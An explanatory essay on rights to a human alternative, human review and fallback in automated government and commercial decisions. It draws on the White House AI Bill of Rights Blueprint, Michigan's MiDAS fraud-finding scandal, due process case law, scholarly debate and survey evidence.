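# The Right to a Human Alternative and Human Fallback in Automated Decisions

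## What does a right to a human alternative promise?

A right to a human alternative is a claim to have a person, instead of software, handle a decision about oneself, or at least review the software's decision. It concerns automated decisions, which are decisions about someone that software makes or strongly shapes, such as refusing a benefit, turning down a loan, or screening out a job applicant. In the United States, the usual reference point is an October 2022 White House text that lists this claim as the last of five principles for automated systems.

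That text, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), is a white paper by the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. The other four principles cover safe and effective systems, protection against discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, and notice and explanation. The project began with an essay, the White House's *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (2021). In it, Eric Lander, then the office's director, and Alondra Nelson, a deputy director, suggested possible rights, including one to "meaningful recourse". The office then held six public panels. Speakers at two of them, one on jobs, schools and housing and the other on welfare, asked for a way to opt out of automated systems and deal with people instead. At the launch, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer imagined project managers using the blueprint as a checklist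 and parents using it to question school administrators.

The office stated on the Blueprint's second page that the text is non-binding, is not government policy, and cannot be the basis of a legal claim against the government. Critics called the principles toothless. Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections* replied that a science office could not have made them enforceable, because enforcement belongs to the federal agencies. Agencies seem to have done little with the Blueprint at first. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) found limited evidence of direct influence in the public records of 15 federal departments. However, its wording was carried into a binding White House memorandum to federal agencies in March 2024, as Friedler and Selbst (2025) show in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* by comparing the two texts side by side (Friedler helped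 to write the Blueprint and contributed to the memorandum).

### Three promises at three moments

The fifth principle is titled "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback". A human alternative is a way to get the same service or decision from a person instead of the automated system. An opt-out is someone's choice, before the decision, to use that alternative. "Human consideration" is the Blueprint's phrase for what lawyers more often call human review, in which a person reconsiders an automated decision. The office also used the phrase for a person's involvement before a decision. An appeal is the affected person's request that someone review, and possibly change, a decision already made. A fallback is a process run by people that takes over when the automated system fails, makes an error or is challenged.

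Suppose Ruth, a hotel cook who has just lost her job, applies for unemployment benefits. Her state's website verifies her identity through a phone app, compares the wages she reports with her employer's records, and gives her claim a fraud score.

The first promise applies before any of that happens. Under the principle the White House published, Ruth should see a brief, clear notice that she may opt out, with instructions she can easily find. If she opts out, a caseworker should take her claim by phone or on paper without undue delay, and she "will not be disadvantaged for that choice". She doesn't have to give a reason, though the White House listed several that people have, from biased or inaccessible software to a preference for paper forms. It cited Colorado as a place where this option was missing. The state's unemployment system required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone,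 no human option was readily available, and many people could not get their benefits.

The second promise applies when a decision is being made. In what the office called sensitive domains, software should not intervene directly in a high-risk situation, such as criminal sentencing or medical care, until a person has considered the case. This is close to what engineers and lawyers call a human in the loop, someone who takes part in every decision before it takes effect, whether or not the affected person asks. Software may still make favorable decisions on its own, so it could approve Ruth's claim automatically.

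It is hard to say whether an automatic refusal of benefits would require human consideration. The office's definition of sensitive domains names health, family planning and care, employment, education, criminal justice and personal finance. It does not name public benefits, though the list is open-ended and an appendix places software that revokes benefits within the Blueprint's general scope. A claim that arises from a lost job might count as employment, personal finance or neither. The threshold also differs between two passages. The one-page statement of the principle calls for human consideration for "adverse or high-risk decisions", while the detailed guidance mentions only high-risk ones. Losing a month's benefit is plainly adverse, but an agency could deny that it is high-risk.

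The third promise applies after the system has acted. If it gives Ruth a high fraud score and stops her payments, she should have timely access to a person who can put things right if the system has failed, it has produced an error, or she wants to contest its effect on her. She doesn't need to prove a mistake to contest the effect. The office's example was a fraud detection system for unemployment insurance that wrongly flagged people whose files contained slight discrepancies. They lost wages and tax refunds without any chance to explain themselves to a person.

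To use the opt-out or the appeal, Ruth has to notice that it exists, ask for it, and wait. Opting out lets her avoid errors she might never have discovered, whereas an appeal helps only once she knows that something has gone wrong. But she has to opt out before she knows how the software would have treated her, and it might have paid her sooner than the caseworker will. A human in the loop protects her even if she never reads a notice. It also demands the most of the agency, which has to involve a person in every case of the relevant kind, not only when someone asks.

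Review after the fact is the most familiar of these arrangements. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), surveyed 41 policies and found that 20 of them restricted "solely" automated decisions or attached conditions to them. One of the most common safeguards was a right to ask that a person review the decision and consider changing it. Where a rule covers only "solely" automated decisions, an agency can avoid it by having a clerk press the final button. The Blueprint applies more widely because its definition of an automated system includes software that merely aids a decision, even if that software doesn't use AI. Ruth could therefore still claim a review if a clerk had signed off on the fraud score.

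Reaching a person helps little if that person won't override the machine. In one of the office's examples, a hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. She found the explanation herself, but the doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief. Reviews can also fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should make people doubt it. The office proposed regular training for everyone who administers the system or interprets its output, ongoing assessment of the results that people and software produce together, and oversight by a body with the power to change the procedure. It offered no evidence that such training works.

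### What a working fallback would look like

The office named seven qualities that fallback should have. Its descriptions are general, so the last column below adds a test of each quality that an auditor could run on Ruth's agency.

| Quality | What the office asked for | A test at Ruth's agency |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | More staff and closer oversight where the system has more power over important outcomes | Does the team that reviews stopped payments have more time per case than the team that corrects addresses? |
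| Accessible | Easy to find and use, above all for people with disabilities and people who had trouble with the software | Ask twenty people who failed the app's identity check to reach a caseworker. How many manage it? |
| Convenient | No unreasonable burden compared with the automated route | If the online form takes half an hour, does the human route cost a day's travel? |
| Equitable | Fair outcomes compared with the automated system's, and fair access for underserved communities | Do rural claimants win reviews as often as city claimants with similar files? |
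| Timely | Fast enough for the system in question, and immediate where time is critical | Does a reviewer reach the case before Ruth misses a payment? |
| Effective | The new decision takes hold everywhere, and the agency undoes the consequences of the old one | A month after Ruth wins, has she received her arrears, and has the fraud flag gone from every linked database? |
| Maintained | The process lasts as long as the automated system does | Three years after launch, does anyone still answer the number printed on the notice? |

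On timeliness, the office counted as time-critical any system that could withhold wages or cause immediate financial penalties, and it wanted human help with such systems to be available immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs. Ruth's stopped payments arguably qualify, which would give her a stronger claim here than under the sensitive-domain rule. Effectiveness mainly concerns whether the system carries out the reviewer's decision, rather than how well the reviewer judges the case. If a caseworker decides in Ruth's favour but the old flag stays in the software, her payments may be stopped again. The office therefore asked for corrections to reach every component of the system and for safeguards against the same error in later decisions.

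The office also wanted organisations to publish figures regularly for as long as the system runs. For the human alternative, these would include how long it takes, how much extra burden it imposes, and aggregate statistics about who chooses it. For review and fallback, they would include the number and type of requests, any repeated requests, and the mean and maximum waiting times for each type of request. The maximum matters because a mean can hide a very long wait. If 99 people wait one day and one person waits 200, the mean is about three days. Statistics on who opts out would matter too, since very low use might mean that people are content with the software or that they never found the notice. The itemised list omits how often reviewers change the result. The one-page statement mentions "outcomes" and "effectiveness", which ought to cover this, but an agency could publish everything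 on the detailed list without showing whether its reviewers ever disagree with the software. The office also accepted that intellectual property, law enforcement or national security might keep a report from the public, in which case it should go to an oversight body.

### Arrangements that already existed

Little of this was new in 2022. The office noted that government benefit programmes generally kept their paper and phone routes after moving online. Staff supervised automated identity checks at airports and borders, and a building manager could open the door when a card reader failed.

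The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights uses call centres as one of its three worked examples. Many companies let a caller dial zero to reach an operator, and newer systems pass a conversation from a chatbot to a human agent when the request becomes complicated. The Blueprint calls this a success, but the same chapter says people often endure a "cumbersome process" to reach a human decision-maker, which is also true of many phone menus. Another example is health insurance navigators, who are trained to guide people through the online marketplace and its eligibility forms. Federal funding for the 2022 plan year was meant to let organisations train and certify more than 1,500 of them. Navigators help people who would otherwise get stuck in the automated process, but they don't replace it and have no power over the result, so they offer less than an opt-out or an appeal would.

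Ballot curing comes closest to what the principle describes. In many parts of the country, software compares the signature on a mail ballot's envelope with the one on file. The software works less well for voters with disabilities, voters with short or hyphenated names, and voters who have changed their name. If it rejects a signature and an election official's own check does not settle the question, a curing law lets the voter confirm their identity or supply a new signature so that the vote counts. Some federal courts have held that the Constitution requires such a procedure. Voters can also use it to correct their own mistakes. In Washington State, a ballot is "challenged" if its signature is missing or mismatched, and the voter can cure either problem, according to *Vote-by-Mail Challenges & Cures in Washington State* (Allard, Grumbach and colleagues, 2026).

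The White House counted at least 24 states with curing laws in 2022. The Movement Advancement Project's *Ballot and Signature Cure Availability* put the number at 32 plus Washington, D.C., in July 2026, while the League of Women Voters counts 35 plus D.C., though the two organisations describe the laws slightly differently. The details are more concrete than the Blueprint's. For the 2026 primary, the Arizona Secretary of State's *Arizona Voters Have Until 5:00 p.m. on Sunday, July 26* (2026) gave voters an exact deadline for resolving signature problems, and Arizona's counties let them do so by text message.

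Spotlight PA (2026) reported on a study of Pennsylvania, where counties handle defective mail ballots differently. Voters who heard about a disqualifying error before Election Day were 25 percentage points more likely to have their vote counted. Those who could also fix it before Election Day, rather than only on the day itself, were 10 points more likely. The study covered mail-ballot errors in general, not mistakes by signature software specifically, and counties that warn voters early may differ in other ways too. Still, the 25-point gap suggests that a right to correct a decision depends heavily on whether anyone tells people about an error in time to fix it.

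### "Where appropriate"

Ruth should be able to opt out in favor of a human alternative "where appropriate", but that condition does not apply to her appeal to a person after a failure, an error or a dispute. The office explained that appropriateness should rest on "reasonable expectations in a given context", with a focus on broad accessibility and protection from especially harmful impacts, but it did not explain who decides. If the agency that bought the software decides, the body with the strongest interest in using it also decides who may avoid it. The one firm minimum comes from other laws, such as disability law, which may require an alternative as a reasonable accommodation.

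Broader exceptions apply to all five principles. The office allowed departures to comply with existing law, to suit "the practicalities of a specific use case", or to balance competing public interests. It added that the principles might not be appropriate, in whole or in part, where an agency uses an automated system to achieve its mission. Nearly everything an agency does serves its mission, so this exception can be read to cover much more than the rare case in which an opt-out would defeat the system's purpose, as it would if a suspected fraudster could decline fraud detection. Ruth's agency could argue that its mission is to pay benefits promptly and accurately, and keep everyone on the website for that reason.

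Police and security agencies have the most freedom to depart from the principles. The office wrote that notice may be inappropriate where it would expose sources or methods, and that the principles do not limit lawful law enforcement or intelligence activities. Lawfare described them as "especially nonbinding to law enforcement". This is awkward because criminal justice is also one of the sensitive domains where the office wanted extra human oversight. People who never learn that a system is in use also can't opt out of it or appeal against it.

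Some of the looseness was deliberate. The office expected later standards to fill in the details for each sector, and Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* defended that approach on the ground that health care, housing and education need different solutions. A hospital and a benefits office probably should not share a deadline. But Ruth would meet several of the open questions in any sector. The Blueprint defines "automated system" and "sensitive domains", but not a human alternative, human consideration or fallback. If Ruth opts out and her caseworker opens a screen showing the same fraud score, has she had a "human-driven" process? The text also allows for "a human or other alternative", so perhaps a second piece of software would do. It is unclear whether the reviewer on appeal should decide the case afresh or only check that the system ran correctly,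 and whether Ruth's payments continue in the meantime. Ruth is also assured that she will suffer no disadvantage for opting out, but the guidance requires only that the human route not be "unreasonably burdensome". A wait of three weeks instead of three days could meet that requirement and still put her at a disadvantage.

Another weakness of the reasonable expectations standard is that expectations follow practice. In 2022 a benefits applicant could reasonably expect a phone line because most programmes still had one. If agencies close those lines, the expectation will fade, and so will the case for calling an opt-out appropriate, unless people have a reason other than habit to expect a human being. The office's own reason was mostly practical. It wrote that a system will fail in some situations no matter how carefully anyone tests it, and that people, who also make mistakes, can serve as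 a check on it.

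## Why should anyone be entitled to a human decision?

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to search for suspicious unemployment insurance claims, declare people guilty of fraud and start collecting money from them. The state later rechecked more than 60,000 of these fraud findings. The software had made some of them alone and others with help from staff, so comparing the two groups provides unusually good evidence of what the staff added.

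The fullest account of MiDAS is a December 2020 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a suit by five claimants. The judge called the software "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS compared what employers and claimants had reported. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. If she missed the deadline, MiDAS found that she had lied. It reached the same finding if she chose certain answers, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The agency's decision rules had no step for determining intent.

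The agency's method created many of the mismatches. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS spread the total evenly across the weeks. Suppose Ruth, the laid-off cook, earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and truthfully reported no income for the other eight. Averaging gives her $500 in every week, so she seems to have hidden $4,000. Khadija Cole, one of the real plaintiffs, had supposedly earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

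After a fraud finding, the agency demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. Patti Jo Cahoo's bill came to $34,475, of which only $7,095 was the alleged overpayment. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, after which the state could take their tax refunds and garnish their wages. But many didn't know about the finding, because the agency had posted notices to online accounts they no longer used or mailed them to old addresses. It had also dropped an earlier form's warning that not responding would lead to a fraud finding. Some claimants were partly at fault; Cahoo, for example, admitted deleting the agency's emails.

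Grant Bauserman appealed on time, but Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency still took his tax refund. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency billed him $19,910 in December 2014. He protested through its website, and the state's hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took the refund in June 2015. The agency declared its findings "null and void" that September, three weeks after he sued.

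The state finished its recheck in August 2017. It covered 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), reported reversing 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. For the 22,589 cases that the computer had started and then passed to an investigator, it reversed 44 percent. (The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier, partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the count as 20,965 of 22,427 cases.)

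Investigators may not have halved the error rate, because the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest. A 44 percent reversal rate is also terrible. Staff who decided cases used the same decision rules as the software, and often the same bad figures. Partway through its recheck of the cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had traced 72 percent of the reversals to averaged wages. Another 15 percent happened because someone reached the claimant and learned something new. In the file of Michelle Davison, another plaintiff, employees' names appear beside every step but one in the relevant period, but none of those employees sent the questionnaire again after she gave the agency a new address.

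In most of the reversals in the final review, claimants had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. MiDAS had therefore correctly identified many overpayments but wrongly classified them as fraud, even though it had no way to determine whether claimants had been dishonest.

*Bauserman* and *Cahoo* ended in settlements, and neither produced a final judgment that MiDAS had violated anyone's rights. An earlier federal case led the state to suspend collections and recheck its findings, and Michigan passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. In *Bauserman*, the state's supreme court held, by four votes to three, that people can sue Michigan for money when it violates their right to due process under the state constitution. The state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan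 Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The plaintiffs' lawyers said that more than 3,000 people would share it (Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, 2024). The agency had wrongly accused roughly 40,000 people, but the class included only those who had paid or lost refunds without a chance to be heard (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023). In *Cahoo*, a federal appeals court ruled for the last two state officials in 2023, and the contractors who had helped to build MiDAS settled in January 2024 (Muyskens, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*, 2024).

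### Due process

The obvious legal argument against a system like MiDAS is due process, the constitutional guarantee that government will use fair procedures before it takes someone's life, liberty or property. Benefits count as property if the law entitles a person to them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered New York welfare recipients whose payments officials could stop before holding a hearing. The Court required the hearing to come first, because a family wrongly cut off from welfare may have nothing to live on while it waits. Recipients had to get notice with reasons, a chance to speak in person and question hostile witnesses, and an explained decision from an impartial decision-maker, who the Court assumed would be a person. The Court thought written submissions were unrealistic for many recipients, some of whom could not write well enough to make their case.

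Six years later, the Court was less generous. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that George Eldridge was not entitled to a hearing before his disability benefits ended. It told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Courts still use this test and can apply it to automated findings like those in Michigan.

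The private interest in such a case is large. The claimant may lose her benefits, her tax refund and part of her wages, and the state has called her a fraud. However, the Court in *Mathews* treated disability benefits as less urgent than welfare because they don't depend on financial need. Unemployment insurance doesn't depend on need either, although people who claim it have just lost their wages.

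The risk of error in Michigan was very high, but the value of extra safeguards depends on what they are. Calling the claimant could have addressed the question of intent, and asking the employer for weekly figures could have exposed the false discrepancies. Having a second official review the same averaged wages would probably have added little. In *Mathews*, the Court did not require a prior hearing partly because disability cases rest on routine medical reports, whereas welfare cases often depend on whether someone is telling the truth. Fraud accusations nearly always depend on that too, so the Court's reasoning favors the claimant here.

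The government can object that investigating tens of thousands of cases is expensive, though Michigan ended up refunding more than $20.8 million. On balance, the *Mathews* test seems to favour contact with a human being before a fraud finding, but only because contact would have reduced errors. An agency could also have reduced errors by no longer averaging wages, and the test provides no basis for preferring a caseworker to better software.

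Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) described how programmers encoded more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, which then made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Citron argued that programmers can change a policy when they turn it into code, without anyone debating or even noticing the change. Her proposed remedies included an audit trail showing which rules the software applied, testing of the code, and a duty on hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result. She also argued that agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion.

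Citron's change to the *Mathews* balancing test is particularly useful because a judge who finds a faulty rule can help everyone to whom the agency applied it. That can justify the cost of examining software in a single hearing, even when the cost looks far too high next to one person's benefits. In Michigan, wage averaging accounted for nearly 5,000 of the first 6,872 reversals among cases with staff involvement. One well-run hearing about Cole's identical weekly wages might have exposed the problem and helped the others affected, if the agency had then corrected the rule for everyone.

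The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* got less than this under the Constitution. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS accused them. The state took their money or refused them new benefits only months or years later, and in the meantime they could have appealed through several levels. The court held that *Goldberg* did not clearly cover that situation, so the officials were immune from the suit. It didn't decide whether the notices were adequate.

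Federal unemployment rules were stricter. In a 2021 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quoted an email in which a US Labor Department official warned the agency's director that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system". The director disagreed, and the Labor Department formally found a violation two months later. The clearest requirement of a human decision in the affair thus came from one federal programme's rules. Constitutional law has moved in the same direction in some criminal cases. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2016 that a risk score could not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community.

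Constitutional arguments do little for someone whom a company turns down. The Fourteenth Amendment restricts what a "State" may do, and courts rarely treat a private firm as the state unless it performs a public function or works closely with officials. The contractors behind MiDAS fell within that exception, and the district court rejected their argument that the Constitution didn't apply to them. A bank that uses its own software to refuse Ruth a loan, or a hotel that uses it to reject her application, would almost never fall within it. She needs a statute or a contract to challenge them, and people who want her to have that protection need an argument that doesn't rest on the Constitution.

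### Reasons that do not rest on accuracy

Lawyers and philosophers have offered several reasons. One is that people have an interest in being heard, even if what they say changes nothing. In Michigan, this interest is hard to separate from accuracy, because hearing people also corrected mistakes. Kristen Mendyk's case comes closest to separating the two. She conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was an accident. A person who listened might not have believed her, but she could have answered the accusation that mattered. The software had no way to take account of her answer.

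This argument does not easily explain why the listener must be the one who decides, or must have any power at all, since a sympathetic operator who can do nothing also listens. In Michigan, for example, the agency's collections unit took calls from people with questions about their fraud findings but told them to hang up and dial customer service, because the agency's policy was not to transfer calls between its toll-free numbers. Few people would count this as being heard. People want someone to consider their account, which is closer to wanting a good procedure than to wanting human company.

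Dignity is a related reason. A fraud finding is a judgement on someone's character, and it seems insulting to make it without considering the person. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and might never be. They add that relying on quantifiable data can change the decision itself. This happened with MiDAS, which checked whether a claimant had returned a form in time instead of whether she had lied. The objection about quantifiable data applies less to newer software that can read a claimant's letter. The moral objection may still apply, depending on whether it is to what current systems can do or to being judged by any machine.

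*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers a version of the dignity argument that an auditor could use. Any rule drawn from data has exceptions, and the paper proposes testing whether a rule respects them by how far it is tailored to the individual, how uncertain it is and how much harm it may do. MiDAS fails on all three counts. It treated everyone who missed a deadline alike, ignored innocent reasons for missing it and imposed penalties of up to four times the debt. But a program that did not accuse anyone when the evidence was weak could pass, while a caseworker who believed that people who don't answer letters are hiding something would fail. The test therefore supports a right to careful treatment, which either a person or a program could provide.

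People also want a human decision-maker so that someone is accountable. MiDAS shows how automation can scatter responsibility. The contractors blamed the agency, which had supplied the decision rules. A senior official testified to having recommended against those rules, without success. The director, whose name was printed on the questionnaires, testified that she was unaware of any "issues" with the system, although her staff and the Labor Department had warned her. The head of collections had no power to stop a collection. Having many people involved did not ensure accountability. That requires an identifiable official who has the authority to change the result and something to lose by ignoring a problem, though that official doesn't have to decide each case personally.

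In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be liable to judgement. A juror who convicts a neighbour could one day be the defendant, and that possibility is part of what makes the verdict legitimate, whether or not it makes the verdict more accurate. A machine can't be accused of a crime, lose its job or need unemployment benefits, so its decisions lack this source of legitimacy however well it performs.

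In Michigan, role reversal has some practical appeal, since a caseworker who could imagine being laid off might also imagine not checking an old benefits account. But that appeal rests on empathy and better results, whereas in the pure form of the argument, role reversal would matter even if the caseworker had no insight. The argument is also more convincing for juries than for officials, because a tenured judge is unlikely ever to claim unemployment benefits, and a caseworker who has to follow the agency's rules exercises little judgement of her own. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson wrote mainly about criminal justice, where the argument seems strongest. It is much harder to believe that the legitimacy of a car loan depends on whether the lender could trade places with the borrower.

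### A right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for a more modest and probably more useful right. Software could still decide first, but the individual could challenge the decision. Kaminski and Urban observe that American proposals for regulating AI concentrated on system-wide measures, such as audits and assessments before use. They would add this individual right, modelled on due process but extending to companies. They see it as continuing a long American tradition in which procedure protects the individual's standing as well as the quality of the result.

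They classify rights to contest by whether the legislature writes precise rules or a broad standard, and by whether it offers only a procedure or also gives people substantive grounds on which to win. The distinction is helpful because Michigan had a rather elaborate procedure but gave claimants less protection on substance. Claimants could ask the agency to reconsider, appeal to an administrative law judge, request a rehearing, go to an appellate commission and then go to court. But the agency treated silence as proof of intent and averaged wages as proof of work, and a claimant who didn't know this could hardly argue against it.

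The five levels of appeal caught few of the errors. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7 percent, and nobody appealed the other 62,784. The state later reversed around 70 percent of the unappealed findings, so most of the people who accepted them, or never heard of them, could have won at least in part. A right to contest needs notice that reaches people and states the actual accusation. Even with such notice, some people will be too busy, frightened or ashamed to use the right.

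### Huq's alternative: a well-calibrated machine

Those figures also support Aziz Huq, the most thorough critic of such a right. His article *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) examines the usual justifications and concludes that none of them supports the right in general. The article deals with government decisions and with machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past data.

Huq argues that no decision is purely a machine's, because people choose what a model should predict, select its training data and decide how to respond to its errors. A right to a human decision is therefore a claim about when a person should be involved, namely when the system deals with an individual case. Machines are also not always harder to understand than people. We can't inspect a caseworker's brain, and her stated reasons may not be her real ones, but an investigator can change one fact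 in a model's input, such as the claimant's address, and see whether the result changes.

Huq then takes up four possible grounds for the right. One is accuracy across the population, but there is no general reason to expect people to be more accurate than machines. Huq cites Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave up an effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes after pressure from residents. The people who took over from it found defective pipes at a far lower rate, so some residents presumably kept bad pipes for longer. Machines can also improve, and a right to avoid them might slow that down. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, quotes Huq as saying the aim should be "better machines rather than their substitution with humans".

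Another ground is the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and a third is that machines don't treat people as individuals or reason properly about them. Huq doesn't think either one requires a human. An automated process can take a claimant's evidence into account, and human officials have long refused people by form letter. A caseworker who distrusts seasonal workers is also generalising from past cases, and less carefully. The last ground concerns wider effects on society, such as the power these tools give to whoever controls them. This worry is serious, but having a human make the decision with the tool would not obviously reduce that power.

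Huq accepts that governments shouldn't use a machine where there is nothing measurable for it to predict, or where the decision calls for an ethical judgement. In other cases, Huq would give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, scores are calibrated when they match actual frequencies. Among claimants with an 80 percent fraud score, for example, about 80 in 100 have committed fraud. Huq's right also includes due process, privacy and equality. It would let people challenge the quality of the machine instead of asking a person to redo their case.

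A similar essay, Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, adds that individual appeals can make things worse. In its example, an algorithm grades students. If wealthy parents lodge most of the objections and fallible reviewers accept some that have no merit, the total number of errors may rise.

MiDAS is weaker evidence against Huq's position than it might seem. It used fixed rules, not machine learning, and it judged dishonesty, a moral question for which the agency had no usable measure. Huq's limits would have ruled it out. A system-wide review eventually corrected most of the errors, reversing about 44,000 findings, many times more than individual appeals could have.

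But that review followed complaints and outside pressure. Each claimant saw a single accusation and couldn't have known that 85 percent of the accusations would not hold up. The agency had the data but did not act on it for almost two years. The director eventually turned off the automatic findings because employees reported that the system was finding fraud too often. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that claimants sued, the Labor Department investigated, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress, called for a full recheck. A right to a well-calibrated decision depends on somebody discovering bad calibration, and individual complaints are one of the main ways that happens. This is a good reason to follow Kaminski and Urban and keep both kinds of remedy.

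Calibration also doesn't protect each individual from error. If an agency punishes everyone with a perfectly calibrated 80 percent score, 20 in every 100 are innocent. Their decisions meet Huq's statistical standard, but they will still want somebody to look at their evidence. Huq can reply that due process is part of the right he proposes, but then that right starts to resemble the human review it was supposed to replace.

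The hardest question for Huq may be how far the exception for moral judgements extends. Huq regards machine decisions as feasible in welfare, hiring, bail and sentencing because these areas have many cases and plenty of past data. Yet many people would say that sentencing is entirely a moral judgement. If they're right, much of what Huq would give to machines falls under the exception, and Huq's position is closer to Solove and Matsumi's than it first appears.

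### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

If Michigan had replaced MiDAS with software that wrongly accused far fewer people than the state's caseworkers did, accuracy would be a reason to let the software make the first decision, and Ruth might reasonably demand that it did. Accuracy could still support human review, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the software overall can still improve its results.

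Suppose, for example, that the software accuses 1,000 people and is wrong about 50 of them. All 50 appeal, along with 100 people who are guilty. The reviewer clears 40 of the innocent (80 percent) and 10 of the guilty (10 percent), so the number of errors falls from 50 to 20. She is wrong in 13 percent of the cases she sees, compared with the software's 5 percent, but she still reduces errors because the appeals bring her the cases in which the software is most likely to be wrong. Now suppose that only 10 of the innocent appeal, along with 200 of the guilty. At the same rates, she clears 8 innocent people and 20 guilty ones, and the number of errors rises to 62. Whether review helps therefore depends heavily on who appeals, as well as on how good reviewers are in practice, which is a separate empirical question. This count also treats clearing a guilty person as just as bad as punishing an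 innocent one. Most legal systems don't, and if punishing the innocent is worse, even the second outcome might be acceptable.

The arguments from dignity and role reversal still hold when software is more accurate, but they have to be weighed against the additional mistakes people would make. If caseworkers would wrongly accuse 100 more people each year than the software, someone who insists on caseworkers has to explain why those 100 people should be wrongly accused for the sake of a more respectful process. Letting people choose can be easier to justify. Ruth may prefer a slower and less accurate human decision about her own benefits, and an opt-out would let her accept that risk without imposing it on others. This works less well where mistakes harm third parties, as they do in bail decisions. The argument from accountability also still holds, although an official who answers for the system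 would provide accountability without deciding any cases.

### What people say they want

Surveys show strong resistance to machines that decide alone. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults about AI in hiring. Seventy-one percent opposed letting it make the final decision and 7 percent were in favour. Opinion was more divided on using it to review applications, with 41 percent against and 28 percent in favour. Yet 47 percent expected AI to be better than humans at treating all applicants in the same way, and only 15 percent expected it to be worse. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,022 American adults, about two-thirds said they would be uncomfortable with banks using AI to decide on loans or landlords using it to screen tenants. For job interviews, an even larger share, 91 percent, wanted a way to correct wrong information about themselves, which is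 a form of the right to contest.

Experiments suggest that the preference for human decisions depends on the task. For *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee gave 228 online participants descriptions of workplace decisions and varied whether a manager or an algorithm had made them. Participants found the two about equally fair for assigning work and setting schedules. For hiring and evaluating staff, they found the algorithm less fair and trusted it less, often because they thought it lacked intuition or couldn't recognise a good candidate. Theo Araujo and colleagues surveyed 958 people in the Netherlands for *In AI We Trust?* (2020). Respondents had mixed views of automated decisions in general, but they often rated software as highly as human experts, or higher, for specific decisions in health, justice and the media.

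People's trust in an algorithm also depends on whether they have seen it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. People seem to forgive mistakes more readily in a person. They may prefer algorithms before they have seen any mistakes. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that participants usually gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. But those participants were making estimates and forecasts, not having decisions made about them.

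*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports the experiments closest to the legal argument. Participants rated the fairness of legal proceedings under a human judge or an AI judge. Other things being equal, they thought the human judge fairer. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand, and an AI judge that did so could seem as fair as a human judge who did not. The preference for a human judge was also linked less to anything distinctively human than to a belief that a human would be more accurate and thorough. If that is right, much of the public's preference could fade as machines improve and agencies learn to give people a proper hearing. However, the participants were judging imaginary cases, and people who have just lost a tax refund because of an automated decision may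 feel differently.

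## How often does human review correct an automated error?

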